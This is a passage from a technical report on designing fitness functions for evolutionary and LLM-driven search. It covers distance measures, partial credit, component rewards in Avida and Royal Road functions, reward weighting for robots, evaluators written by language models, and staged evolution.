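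For eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the error below 0.003. If that error is spread evenly, each pair misses by roughly a hundredth of the radius. Georgiev and colleagues take this as a hint that seven is the maximum. They also compare the count of free numbers with the count of conditions, one for each pair. Each cylinder's position takes four numbers, and six are subtracted from the total because moving or turning the whole arrangement makes no difference. This leaves 22 free numbers for 21 conditions with seven cylinders, but only 26 for 28 conditions with eight.

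Neither argument settles whether an arrangement with zero loss exists. The loss of 0.003 is only an upper limit on the smallest possible loss, and the search may have missed an arrangement with zero loss. Having more conditions than free numbers makes a solution unlikely but not impossible, because some conditions may follow from the others. For instance, x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0 are three conditions on two numbers, and they have a solution.

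The success with seven cylinders makes the failure with eight more informative, because it shows that the score and the search can solve a very similar problem. The evidence would be stronger still if many independent runs all stopped at the same arrangement. Rounding errors can make nearly parallel cylinders appear to meet very far away, so the evaluator required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. It would therefore have rejected even a real solution if any contact lay outside the cube.

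A near miss is no evidence that success is possible, either. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to place points in the plane, with no three in a line, so that no six of them formed a convex hexagon. The score was the number of convex hexagons. With 17 points, AlphaEvolve got this number down to one, but it can't reach zero, because mathematicians had already proved that any 17 such points include six that form a convex hexagon.

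### Giving partial credit to an invalid answer

Many targets combine a quantity to increase with a rule that a solution must not break. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) addresses one such problem. Each cell in a grid of m rows and n columns holds a 0 or a 1, and the task is to place as many 1s as possible without any three rows and three columns having 1s at all nine crossings. The largest possible number of 1s is the Zarankiewicz number for that grid.

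Rejecting every grid with a violation gives no credit to a dense grid that a few changes would repair. Bhan and colleagues therefore had each program produce two grids. The first must be valid, and it scores −1 if it breaks the rule. Otherwise it earns one point for each 1, and the evaluator doubles that score if it equals the best so far or quadruples it if it is higher.

The second grid may break the rule, and its score depends on how badly:

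½ × (1 − violations / expected violations), or 0 if that is negative

The expected number of violations is roughly what a random grid with the same number of ones would have. For example, a random grid of 11 rows and 21 columns with 116 ones would have about 446 violations. A program whose second grid has 116 ones and 20 violations scores about 0.48.

The second grid adds at most half a point, while each extra 1 in the first grid adds at least one point. The second score therefore breaks ties, much as branch distance does within one approach level. It can separate two programs whose valid grids are equally good, or two whose first grids are both invalid.

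The formula gives any second grid with no violations the full half point, however few 1s it contains, so a program can earn it by submitting its valid first grid twice. If many programs did this, the second score would no longer distinguish them. Also rewarding the number of 1s in the second grid would favor programs that use it for denser attempts.

The search established the previously unknown exact values for three grids, including 116 for the 11-by-21 grid, and gave lower bounds for 41 others. It also matched four of the seven known values that Bhan and colleagues tried. Each grid size cost about $15 to $30. These results don't isolate the effect of the second grid, because the system also had strong language models and a schedule for switching between them. The search started from a program that produced sparse grids, so it didn't face a bootstrap problem.

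A simpler way to combine a quantity and a rule is to subtract a penalty for each violation. In a problem about sets of whole numbers up to N, Georgiev and colleagues scored each set by its size divided by N, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. Size divided by N can't exceed 1, so one violation brings the score to zero or below. Any set with a positive score is therefore valid, and the scores of invalid sets still reflect how many violations they have.

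### Showing the measurements to the language model

In LLM-driven evolutionary search, a measured distance determines which candidates survive, and it can also go into the prompt to influence what the language model writes next. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) compared prompts with different amounts of this information.

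Mimetic operators are formulas that approximate derivatives on a grid while preserving laws such as conservation. In this system, a language model chose an operator's structure, and ordinary code calculated the coefficients. A fixed verifier then checked the operator's accuracy, stability and several exact identities, and accepted or rejected it. The model received no information about earlier attempts, only their structure, their full measurements, or an "illumination" archive, which usually means a collection of good examples of different kinds.

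| Source of the proposals | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, full measurements | 66 of 120 | 55.0% |
| Language model, illumination archive | 64 of 120 | 53.3% |
| Rules based on expert knowledge | 120 of 240 | 50.0% |
| Language model, structure only | 32 of 120 | 26.7% |
| Language model, no earlier attempts | 20 of 120 | 16.7% |
| Uniform random choice | 32 of 240 | 13.3% |

The language model did about as well as the expert rules when it had measurements, but without them it was not significantly better than random choice after a correction for multiple comparisons. This suggests that the measurements made a large difference, but the experiment can't fully establish it. De Curtò and de Zarzà scheduled the three language models separately for each condition, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

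The strongest operator came from the condition that showed only structure, not from one with more feedback. Its error on a test equation was about 63 times smaller than that of an earlier design. But one result from 120 attempts is weak evidence of which prompt would produce the best operator next time. Full measurements made acceptable proposals more frequent, which is what's needed when no candidate passes yet.

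After a failed proposal, the system sometimes gave the model a diagnosis and asked for a refined version, but this had no clear benefit. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 refined proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%). Of the 638 proposals for which no coefficients existed and the system could identify the conflicting equations, 637 failed on the same group of equations. That group links all parts of the operator, so a small repair to one part would rarely fix the failure. An error message that names the failed check may therefore be much less useful than measurements that show which structures come closest.

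### Choosing a distance

A good starting point for the distance is the last number the evaluator computes before it returns pass or fail. If the code has already reduced the answer to true or false, the designer can work backwards to the comparison that produced it, as the flag transformations do. The distance should be zero when the candidate passes the target test and above zero otherwise. The designer can check this quickly by running a few known passes and near misses through the evaluator.

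The distance should also cover the same period as the test. A robot passes the lamp test if it touches the lamp at any time in thirty seconds. If the score uses only its final position, a robot that drives within a few centimetres of the lamp and continues past it may score worse than one that barely moved. It is better to use the robot's smallest distance from the lamp during the run. The same problem arises in software when a program checks a condition on every pass through a loop, and McMinn describes a tool that takes the smallest distance over all the passes.

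A designer with several conditions has to choose between ranking them and adding up their distances. Ranking, which the approach level uses, suits conditions that a candidate has to meet in order. Adding suits conditions that depend on one another, because the search can then accept a candidate that does slightly worse on one condition and better on another. The units matter in a sum, because a distance that never exceeds 1 will have little effect on the search if another runs into the thousands.

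Some distances can shrink for uninteresting reasons, and the formula should allow for this. Georgiev and colleagues searched for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. Bunching the corners together would make many distances nearly equal, so they divided the error by the square of the shortest side, which makes the score of a bunched polygon worse. (AlphaEvolve also found less predictable loopholes, and a later section discusses how to check for them.)

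### Signs of a bad distance

Ties are the easiest problem to detect. The designer can take random walks, as Albunian and colleagues did, and count how many steps pass before the score changes. This works for any kind of candidate. In the Java classes they studied, search did better on more rugged landscapes, where scores jump up and down between neighbours, although researchers usually regard ruggedness as a bad sign. These landscapes were so flat that any variation tended to mean more information. A score that jumps around may therefore be better than one that hardly ever changes.

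Deception is a more serious problem. McMinn gives an example in which a program sets r to 0 if d is 0 and to 1/d otherwise, and the target needs r to be 0. The branch distance is the size of r. It is 1 at d = 1 and 0.025 at d = 40, so the search keeps increasing d, although the only solution is d = 0. The score would keep improving towards zero without reaching it, so the run would look healthy throughout. The earlier test for deception, which starts from a known solution, would expose the problem, because d = 1 is right next to the solution but has the worst score of any positive whole number.

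If the score keeps stopping at the same value above zero, the search may be in a dead end, or the target may be impossible. The designer can run the same search on a similar problem with a known solution, as the seven-cylinder problem was for the eight-cylinder one. If the search fails there too, the distance or the search method probably needs changing. If it succeeds, the original target is more likely to be impossible, though the harder problem may still have dead ends that the easier one lacks.

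## Rewarding component behaviours

A distance guides the search only if it shrinks as candidates get closer to a solution, and for some targets the obvious distance doesn't. Suppose the target is a program that computes EQU ("equals"), which takes two strings of bits and outputs a third, with a 1 wherever the inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The obvious distance is the number of wrong output bits. A program that computes XOR, which outputs a 1 wherever the inputs differ, needs only its output negated to compute EQU, but it gets every bit wrong and so receives the worst possible score. A program that prints only 0s scores better, because it gets about half the bits right on random inputs.

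The designer can instead reward XOR and other simple functions whose code a program for EQU could reuse.

### The Avida experiment

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested this approach with Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Each population started as 3,600 identical programs. These could copy themselves but couldn't compute any logic function, and 35 of each one's 50 instructions did nothing. Copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted instructions. Each new program replaced its parent or one of the parent's eight neighbours on a grid.

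In Avida, a program that computes a rewarded function gets more computing time and so leaves more copies. No separate step ranks the candidates. A program earned a reward only if its output was right in all 32 bits, and it could earn each reward only once.

| Function | An output bit is 1 when | Reward multiplies computing time by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input bit is 0 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 2 |
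| AND | A and B are both 1 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 (or the reverse) | 4 |
| OR | at least one of them is 1 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 (or the reverse) | 8 |
| NOR | neither is 1 | 16 |
| XOR | exactly one is 1 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are equal | 32 |

The only logic instruction in Avida's language is nand. The reward for computing a function multiplies a program's computing time by 2^n, where n is the smallest number of nand operations that can compute the function. EQU needs five, more than any other function in the table. A program that computes all nine functions has its computing time multiplied by 2^25, or about 34 million.

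Lenski and colleagues compared three kinds of reward scheme and left everything else the same.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row tested 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. A lack of attempts therefore doesn't explain their failure. Zero successes in 50 runs are consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%, so the result doesn't prove that EQU cannot evolve without the other rewards.

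The shorter programs may be part of the explanation. In the populations that succeeded, genomes tended to grow before EQU appeared, so the simpler rewards may have helped partly by preserving longer programs, which gave evolution more code to build on.

### Which components EQU needed

The middle row of the table combines 36 schemes that each left out one or two of the eight simpler functions. Every scheme produced EQU in at least one of its ten populations, so no single function or pair was essential. The drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance (p = 0.08). When all nine functions earned rewards, the immediate parents of the first EQU programs could already compute four to eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. Each simpler function was missing from at least one of these parents.

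The experiment tested schemes with six simpler rewards and with none, but nothing in between, so it does not show how few would have been enough. It does suggest that a designer with a long list of plausible components need not worry much about missing one.

The simpler functions helped because EQU reused their code. In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the first program to compute EQU had 60 instructions, and blanking out any one of 35 of them stopped it from computing EQU. The program also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. A reward for a behaviour that shares nothing with the solution would probably have helped much less, however easy that behaviour was to evolve.

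This population's path to EQU also included steps that reduced fitness. Of the 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 reduced it. Step 110 broke the program's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genome, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the step 110 mutation in the first program that could compute EQU, the program lost that ability, so the harmful mutation had been necessary on that route.

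In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. An algorithm that rejects every child that scores worse than its parent, such as the (1+1) EA, would have discarded the organisms carrying these mutations, although it might have reached EQU another way.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by choosing a target that could be built from simpler, useful functions. They answer that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer in biology, where the dispute is about whether complex features can arise through useful intermediate forms. For a designer, though, the complaint points to a real difficulty, because someone has to work out what the components of a new task are. The experimenters already had a complete list of the simpler logic functions and knew how many nand operations each one needed.

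### Royal Road functions and hitchhiking

Rewards for components can also slow a search down. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) describes a problem meant to be easy for a genetic algorithm, the common kind of evolutionary search that uses both crossover and mutation. The target is a string of 64 ones, divided into eight blocks of eight bits. Each complete block earns 8 points. Completing both blocks of a neighbouring pair earns another 16 points, completing half the string another 32, and completing the whole string another 64. Mitchell and colleagues expected crossover to join complete blocks from different parents and the bonuses to reinforce each combination.

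They then removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, expecting the algorithm to slow down, but it became faster. Over 50 runs of each version, it took an average of 427 generations without the bonuses and 590 with them. The standard errors were 34 and 50 generations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause was hitchhiking, in which bad parts of a candidate spread through the population because they sit beside a valuable part. Suppose string A has completed the first two blocks and string B has completed only the seventh. With the bonus for pairs, A scores 8 + 8 + 16 = 32 and B scores 8. Copies of A soon fill the population, all carrying A's unfinished seventh block. B dies out, and the population has to rediscover the seventh block. Without the bonus, A scores 16, only twice as much as B. B's descendants then survive longer and have more chances to pass on the seventh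 block through crossover.

Both versions rewarded the eight blocks, and the extra bonuses made an otherwise successful fitness function somewhat worse. These results are therefore not evidence against rewarding components in general. If only the complete string were rewarded, finding it would be expected to take on the order of 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) evaluations.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest used a simpler version in which only the eight blocks earn points. The genetic algorithm took 61,334 evaluations on average. A hill climber that works like the (1+1) EA, but flips exactly one random bit each time, took only 6,179. Two other hill climbers, which accepted only improvements, never reached the target within 256,000 evaluations. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest explain that accepting ties lets the first hill climber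 explore the plateaus between finished blocks. It also keeps only one string, so hitchhiking cannot wipe out a block it has finished.

A population could in principle do much better than this. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest analysed an idealised algorithm that draws random strings and saves each block the first time it appears. It would need about 700 evaluations, but it works only if the blocks that matter are known in advance. To get closer to this ideal, they recommend a large population, enough mutation, and selection strong enough to preserve a finished block but not so strong that the string containing it takes over the population. These aims partly conflict because a high mutation rate also destroys finished blocks.

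They tried smaller rewards on strings of 128 bits. Every string started with a fitness of 1 and gained 0.2 for each level it reached. The first level required any complete block, and the second required any complete pair. Completing a pair therefore raised fitness from 1.2 to 1.4, a gain of 17%. The genetic algorithm now reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill climber, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither algorithm completed the whole string within a million evaluations. They had also changed the population size and the type of crossover, so the smaller rewards may explain only part of the improvement.

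Avida's rewards were far steeper than this, yet nearly half the populations evolved EQU. This is perhaps because a new program can replace only its parent or a neighbour, so even a very successful one needs many generations to spread across the grid.

### Adding, multiplying and weighting rewards

After choosing the components, the designer has to combine their scores into one number. In the 1990s, Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved controllers for a small robot that picks up objects and drops them outside the walls of an arena. Their fitness function rewarded intermediate steps, such as getting close to an object and picking it up, as well as the final release.

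*Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots* (Nolfi, 1996) describes a version of the task with five cylinders in a 60 by 35 centimetre arena. The robot has to explore without hitting the walls, line up with a cylinder, pick it up, carry it to a wall while avoiding the other cylinders, line up with the wall and let go.

To compare ways of combining rewards, suppose an engineer reduces the task to three scores: the shares of trials in which the robot picks up a cylinder, brings one to the wall and releases one outside. The specialist below always picks up a cylinder but never takes it anywhere, while the finisher completes the task in 30% of trials and does nothing in the rest.

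| Controller | Three scores | Sum | Product | Product of (1 + score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Specialist | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Finisher | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.027 | 2.197 |

The sum gives the specialist credit, which the search needs when no robot has got any further. But it also ranks the specialist above the finisher, so selection may discard a robot that passes the target test in almost a third of its trials.

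Multiplying the component scores ranks a robot that completes the whole task first, but it gives a robot that does well on only some components the same zero as a beginner. If no robot in the first generation releases a cylinder outside the arena, they all score zero and selection again can't distinguish between them.

The last column works like the rewards in Avida, where a missing function leaves the total unchanged instead of reducing it to zero. It ranks all three robots sensibly, but by a small margin. A finisher that succeeded in only 20% of trials would score 1.2³, or about 1.73, and rank below the specialist.

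Another remedy is to give the release a larger weight when adding the scores. If the release has weight w and the other two scores have weight 1, a robot that completes the task in a share s of trials scores s × (2 + w). It beats the specialist when s is greater than 1/(2 + w). With w = 1, it has to succeed in more than a third of trials. With w = 8 the threshold is 10%, and with w = 98 it is 1%.

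A very large weight brings back the danger of hitchhiking. With w = 98 and selection in proportion to score, a robot that completes the task in half of its trials gets 50 times as many offspring as the specialist, and its descendants may replace robots that are much better at picking up cylinders. Selection by rank limits the takeover, because it ignores the size of the gap, but the weights still decide who ranks first. The designer also has to choose them before any candidate has shown the later behaviours, with little idea of what scores to expect. (A later section describes what happens when the proxy rewards outweigh the target.)

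Some rewards should also depend on the situation. Nolfi notes that his robot should approach a cylinder when its gripper is empty and avoid it when the gripper is full, although only one of its seven sensor readings differs between the two cases. A reward for being near cylinders would help the robot learn to pick one up but then discourage it from carrying that cylinder to the wall. The engineer could give this reward only while the gripper is empty.

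Ferrauto and Nolfi, in *An iCub Evolving Reaching and Grasping Skills*, used six weighted rewards to evolve a controller for a simulated humanoid robot that had to lift a ball from a table. The robot earned rewards for:

- bringing its hand near the ball
- touching the ball with its palm
- opening its fingers when far from the ball
- closing its fingers near the ball
- closing its fingers around the ball
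- holding and lifting the ball.

In five runs of 2,000 generations, the best robots succeeded in 50% to 77% of trials. Ferrauto and Nolfi added the rewards to make helpful variations more likely and to encourage abilities that the full task requires. They report no runs with fewer rewards or different weights, so the results show that this combination can work but not which parts were necessary.

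The designer can also avoid weights by using Pareto selection, which keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats across all the components. Another option is to change the rewards as the population improves. Both methods are covered later in this report.

### How much the designer builds in

Every component reward contains an assumption about how to solve the task. Nelson and colleagues use a seven-class scale for such prior knowledge.

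| Class | What earns fitness | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Giving the known correct output for each input | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in a particular way, such as turning when a front sensor detects something | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple ability at first, then more complex ones | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Particular ways of acting, together with full or partial completion of the task | Moderate |
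| Environmental incremental | Doing the task in surroundings that become harder | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing better than other robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Completing the task, by any method | Very low |

Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common in their survey, and designers usually arrived at them by trial and error. The two differ in the terms they contain. A behavioural term measures how the robot acts, and an aggregate term measures what it has achieved. For a robot that has to reach a light, time spent facing the light is a behavioural term and arriving at it is an aggregate one. Even a score for getting closer includes some knowledge of the solution, because it assumes that closer is better, which was false for the lamp behind the wall.

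This is why they object that such rewards mostly refine a human's own strategy. If the designer rewards a robot for turning when its front sensors detect something, evolution will produce robots that turn in that situation, whether or not turning is the best way to avoid obstacles. Rewarding a sequence of abilities is even more restrictive, because the designer chooses the intermediate steps as well as the target behaviour, and those steps may not lead to it.

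Nolfi's experiments give this objection some indirect support. He compared five neural networks as controllers for the cylinder task. In one, he assigned two modules in advance, one for when the gripper was empty and one for when it was full, which he considered the most reasonable way to divide the task. Another network had spare modules, and evolution decided when to use each of them. This network performed significantly better than the first. Its modules switched according to low-level patterns in the sensors and motors, and did not correspond to anything an observer would call "approach" or "avoid".

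So even a sensible breakdown of a task may not match how a good controller works. But Nolfi was comparing the structure of networks, and a reward for picking up a cylinder does not determine which part of the network controls that action. Ferrauto and Nolfi's robot also found a method that its six rewards did not specify, bending its torso towards the table and pressing down on the ball to stop it rolling away while its fingers closed around it.

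The objection applies much more strongly to behavioural terms than to rewards for partial achievements. Avida's rewards depended only on a program's output, and the 23 successful populations evolved very different solutions, with between 17 and 43 instructions essential to EQU. When a designer can reward either "the cylinder is in the gripper" or "the robot turns towards the cylinder", the first usually leaves more room for an unexpected method. Sometimes, though, the initial candidates differ only in the second, and rewarding the turn may then be necessary to get the search started.

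It is hard to say how much this freedom matters in practice. The most complex behaviours in the survey by Nelson and colleagues combined three or four simpler ones. Of the four papers they cite for these results, three used fitness functions that incorporated relatively little prior knowledge, and one used a function that favoured a known solution. Complex behaviour therefore doesn't always require detailed rewards, but four papers are too few to say which approach works better.

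### Evaluators written by language models

A language model can propose component behaviours and write code to score them within seconds, but choosing among its proposals is harder. One way is to run a search with each proposed fitness function and compare how often the resulting candidates pass the target test. If no candidates pass, all the fitness functions tie at zero, so the bootstrap problem recurs in choosing a fitness function.

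*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related "chicken-and-egg dilemma" in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Anyone who could write a good measure for choosing among reward functions could arguably have written a good reward function already. This argument is weaker for a task with a clear target test. Such a test is often easy to write and entirely trustworthy, but it gives no useful information about the early failures.

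In one system, people judge the behaviour produced by reward functions that GPT-4 writes. GPT-4 writes 16 functions per generation, each a sum of components. In a driving task, for example, the components covered speed, collisions, smoothness and distance from obstacles. The system trains an agent with each function and shows people pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, of the resulting behaviour. They choose the better video or declare a tie. Elo rating, a method used to rank chess players, turns these choices into fitness scores. GPT-4 then changes one component of a successful function or combines components from two successful functions, using people's comments on what needs to improve.

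This can work when every agent fails, because people can often tell which of two bad drivers is better without writing down a formula or assigning weights.

After seven generations, a new group of people compared the best agents from each method. In the driving task, REvolve's agent had an Elo score of 1575, just below a human driver's 1586. An agent trained on an expert-designed reward function scored 1397, even though Hazra and colleagues had chosen that function's weights by an exhaustive grid search. REvolve also outperformed the expert rewards in tasks where a humanoid robot had to run and a robotic hand had to open a door.

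The human judgements seem to have helped. A version of REvolve that used a hand-written fitness measure and automatic feedback did worse on all three tasks, even when the final agents were scored on that same measure. However, Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds, because the method takes so much computing and human time. Each generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, and 10 people each judged 20 pairs of videos.

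Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, replaced the people with a language model and chose the evaluator before the main search began. They studied two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot arm has to move a tower of four cubes between containers by the rules of the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 15 moves. In the second, an agent in a kitchen has to put an apple in the microwave, switch it on and put bread in the fridge. The language model wrote 24 candidate programs to control the robot or agent in each task without any evolution, and none ever succeeded.

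MEMENTO runs one initial program ten times and records what happens. The language model then writes eight evaluators, each of which turns the recordings into a score and more detailed measurements. The model compares these evaluators ten times, independently, and the one with the most votes becomes the parent of the next eight. After five rounds, the system stops changing the winning evaluator and uses it to evolve the control programs.

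With the chosen evaluator, the final programs succeeded in 97% of trials on the tower and 100% in the kitchens used for the search, averaged over three seeds. When Sygkounas and colleagues instead used the first evaluator the model wrote, the success rate stayed at zero on both tasks. The search procedure was the same, so the choice of evaluator appears to explain the difference.

The comparison doesn't show how good the model's judgement was. The final evaluator had gone through several rounds of rewriting, and Sygkounas and colleagues did not test one picked at random from the last round. Perhaps most evaluators from that round would have been good enough. A good evaluator was also not enough by itself, since success was again zero on both tasks when the search used the same evaluator without crossover between programs.

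Sygkounas and colleagues also checked whether the evaluator's scores agreed with real success, which had played no part in selecting the programs. Across 54 selected programs per task, the correlation was 0.92 for the tower and 0.87 for the kitchen. This is reassuring about the end of the search, where high scores usually meant success, but it is weaker evidence about the beginning, when every program may fail and selection depends entirely on how the evaluator ranks the failures. The correlation can be high because successful programs score higher than failed ones, even if the evaluator ranks the failures poorly.

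To test how well each evaluator ranks failed attempts, a designer could borrow from REvolve and ask people to compare a few dozen pairs of those attempts, then count how often the evaluator agrees with their judgements. This needs no successful candidate or training runs, but it assumes that people can recognise progress on the task, which may be reasonable for stacking cubes but less so for a mathematical construction.

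An evaluator chosen this early may also miss failures that appear only in later programs. MEMENTO's judgements all concern recordings of the initial program, which may never get far enough to make mistakes such as dropping the last cube. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest evolving the evaluator again from recordings of later programs. Scores from the old and new evaluators would not be comparable, so the system would have to rescore its current best program before comparing new ones with it.

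## Starting from easier tasks or better candidates

The fitness functions in the last two sections give partial credit on the full task. A designer can also keep the score simple and change how the search starts, either by setting an easier task first or by supplying candidates that are closer to the target.

### A sequence of scores

Staged evolution uses a series of fitness functions, G0, G1 and so on, ending with G, which scores the real task. Fukunaga's *Application of an Incremental Evolution Technique to Spacecraft Design Optimization* pairs these functions with a schedule, t0, t1 and so on, that sets how long the search uses each one. The times add up to a fixed total, so each generation spent on an easier task leaves one fewer for the real task.

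Fukunaga tried two-stage evolution to design a small Mars probe that had to bury itself in the ground on impact. Each design specified the probe's length and diameter. Its score was the depth the probe reached divided by the probe's length. A probe that bounced off scored zero, and a physically impossible design scored below zero. The population evolved for 30 generations on soil of a different hardness, then for 70 on the target soil.

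Starting on the softest soil gave significantly better results than using the real soil throughout, averaged over 30 runs of each. Starting on the hardest soil gave significantly worse results.

To find out why, Fukunaga sampled designs across the whole range. On the softest soil, every physically possible probe penetrated the ground, so the region of zero scores disappeared. The best designs were still about half a foot long and half an inch in diameter. Fukunaga suggests that an early stage helps if its good solutions resemble those of the target task and its scores are easier to search. A task that seems easier to a person may not meet either condition.

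A designer can check the second condition by sampling scores, but the first is hard to check before any candidate has passed the target test. The probe experiment also had no bootstrap problem, since some designs already penetrated the real soil. It therefore shows that an early stage can speed up a search, but not whether it can start one that would otherwise stall.

### How many stages

Gomez and Miikkulainen's 1997 study comes closer to that case. They evolved controllers to catch prey that at first stood still, then raised the prey's speed in steps until the population faced the full task. *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers* (Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen) reports that these controllers were more efficient and more general than those Gomez and Miikkulainen evolved without stages, and that the stages helped evolution to start. A controller can run into stationary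 prey by chance, so the first stage can reward some controllers that would never catch moving prey.

Speed is a convenient setting because the designer can always add a stage between two others. Suppose a controller can catch still prey, and one in a million of its mutated copies can catch prey at full speed. If half speed is added as a stage and each of the two steps succeeds once in 2,000 copies, the expected number of trials falls from a million to 4,000. Four smaller steps that each succeed once in 1,000 copies would also take 4,000 trials, so the extra stages would gain nothing. It makes sense to start with few stages and add one where the population stops improving.

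Staging takes little work for a task like this because the same target test works at every speed, so the designer doesn't have to invent or check a new measure. If a task has no setting like speed to adjust, each stage needs its own score, and staging may take as much work as designing a proxy.

Training in stages doesn't always help. Duarte and colleagues cite a study by Christensen and Dorigo in which a group of connected robots had to move towards a light while avoiding holes. Evolving on the whole task worked at least as well as training on its parts in turn or making the surroundings gradually harder. Duarte and colleagues call this task "highly integrated". The robots had to do both things at once, so practising one alone may have prepared them poorly.

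### Three stages on a real robot

In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved controllers for a robot that hung from an overhead frame and steered by camera. Each generation of 30 controllers took about an hour and a half to test. A controller's fitness was its worst score from four starting directions.

The first task was to approach a strip of white paper 150 centimetres wide. Two runs that started from random controllers made little progress in 15 generations, because noise dominated the scores. Harvey and colleagues then watched a random population and picked a controller that moved forward and changed its movement when the paper came into view. They filled the first generation of two new runs with copies of it, and both runs produced very fit controllers in fewer than ten generations.

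Here, a person judged 30 controllers in place of the fitness function for one round of selection. This takes much less work than designing a proxy if the behaviour is easy to watch and the person can recognise which failed attempts are promising.

For the second stage, Harvey and colleagues took the population from generation 12 and replaced the wide strip with one 22 centimetres wide. Within six generations, they had a controller that could find the narrow strip from many positions. It could also follow a moving cylinder, although it had never evolved on one. (Duarte and colleagues list the moving target as a third stage, but Harvey and colleagues used it only as a test.)

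In the third stage, the robot saw a triangle and a rectangle and was rewarded for approaching only the triangle. Evolution started from the last population of the second stage and produced successful controllers in about 15 generations.

Harvey and colleagues also ran the second task without the first, starting from the same copied controller. High-scoring controllers appeared after 15 generations, compared with up to 18 for the two stages together, so staging saved no time. The controllers from the direct run did much worse than the staged ones on more general versions of the task, but this comparison uses only one run of each kind, which Harvey and colleagues say is too little data for a statistical conclusion.

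### Minimal competence first, then only wins

A designer can also let each candidate's own results decide which score applies to it. Nelson, Grant and colleagues did this in *Evolution of Complex Autonomous Robot Behaviors using Competitive Fitness* for a robot version of Capture the Flag, in which two teams in a maze each try to reach the other's goal. The researchers wanted to select on wins alone, but random controllers never won.

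Their fitness function has two modes. Each controller plays two games against a random opponent. If it wins neither, it scores −α(D − d) when d is less than D and 0 otherwise, where d is the distance its best robot travelled, D is half the maze's longest dimension, and α is a constant that sets the size of the penalty. The function also deducts points for getting stuck or sending the motors commands outside their range. If the controller wins at least one game, its score depends only on the results: 0.5 points for a win and a loss, 1 for a win and a draw, or 3 for two wins.

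With D = 2 metres, α = 1 and no deductions, the scores could look like this:

| Distance travelled | Results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | No wins | −1.5 |
| 1.5 m | No wins | −0.5 |
| 2.5 m | No wins | 0 |
| 0.5 m | One win, one loss | 0.5 |
| 2.5 m | Two wins | 3 |

The better half of the population produces offspring that replace the other half. Once half the controllers have won a game, distance no longer affects selection. The designer therefore needs no schedule for phasing out the assumption that robots should travel far, and later controllers can win in any way they find.

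Apart from deductions, the function still gives the same score of zero to every controller that travels at least 2 metres but never wins. The first mode is therefore enough only if robots that get around the maze sometimes come across the goal by chance. If they do, it takes very little effort to design, because the designer needs only one crude measure that makes success possible, and that measure doesn't have to stay accurate all the way to the target.

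Nelson and colleagues also tested whether easier mazes helped. Two populations evolved in the hardest maze from the start, while two others went through a series of seven mazes, moving on each time they won enough games. The best controller from each population then played 240 games against a hand-written one. One population of each kind produced a controller that won a modest majority, so the easier mazes gave no clear advantage. Nelson and colleagues think the first mode already made up for the difficult start. With only two populations of each kind, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

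### When the population has learned the wrong thing

The main risk of staging is that a population becomes too specialised on one stage to adapt to the next. Harvey and colleagues saw a sign of this when they changed the target from the wide strip to the narrow one. The controller that was best at approaching the wide strip did very poorly, and a different member of the same population did best. If they had carried over only the best wide-strip controller, the second stage would have started from a poor candidate.

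A simple precaution is to carry over the whole population and rescore it on the new task before choosing parents. If all the scores tie, the step is too large or the population has lost the variety it needs. The designer can then go back to an earlier saved population or add a stage in between.

Switching early may also help. Fukunaga switched at generation 30 of 100 because earlier experiments had worked best with an early change. A fixed date can come too soon for an unlucky run, however, and a performance threshold, like the one Nelson and colleagues used for their mazes, avoids this. But if the threshold is too strict, the population may spend many generations perfecting a skill that the next task doesn't need. (The next section covers methods that switch between subgoals automatically.)

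Returning to earlier tasks guards against forgetting them. In one run by Nelson and colleagues, the population took 250 generations to get through its sequence of mazes. The sequence then repeated, and the population completed four more cycles in the next 200 generations, so it had either retained what it needed or relearned it fairly quickly.

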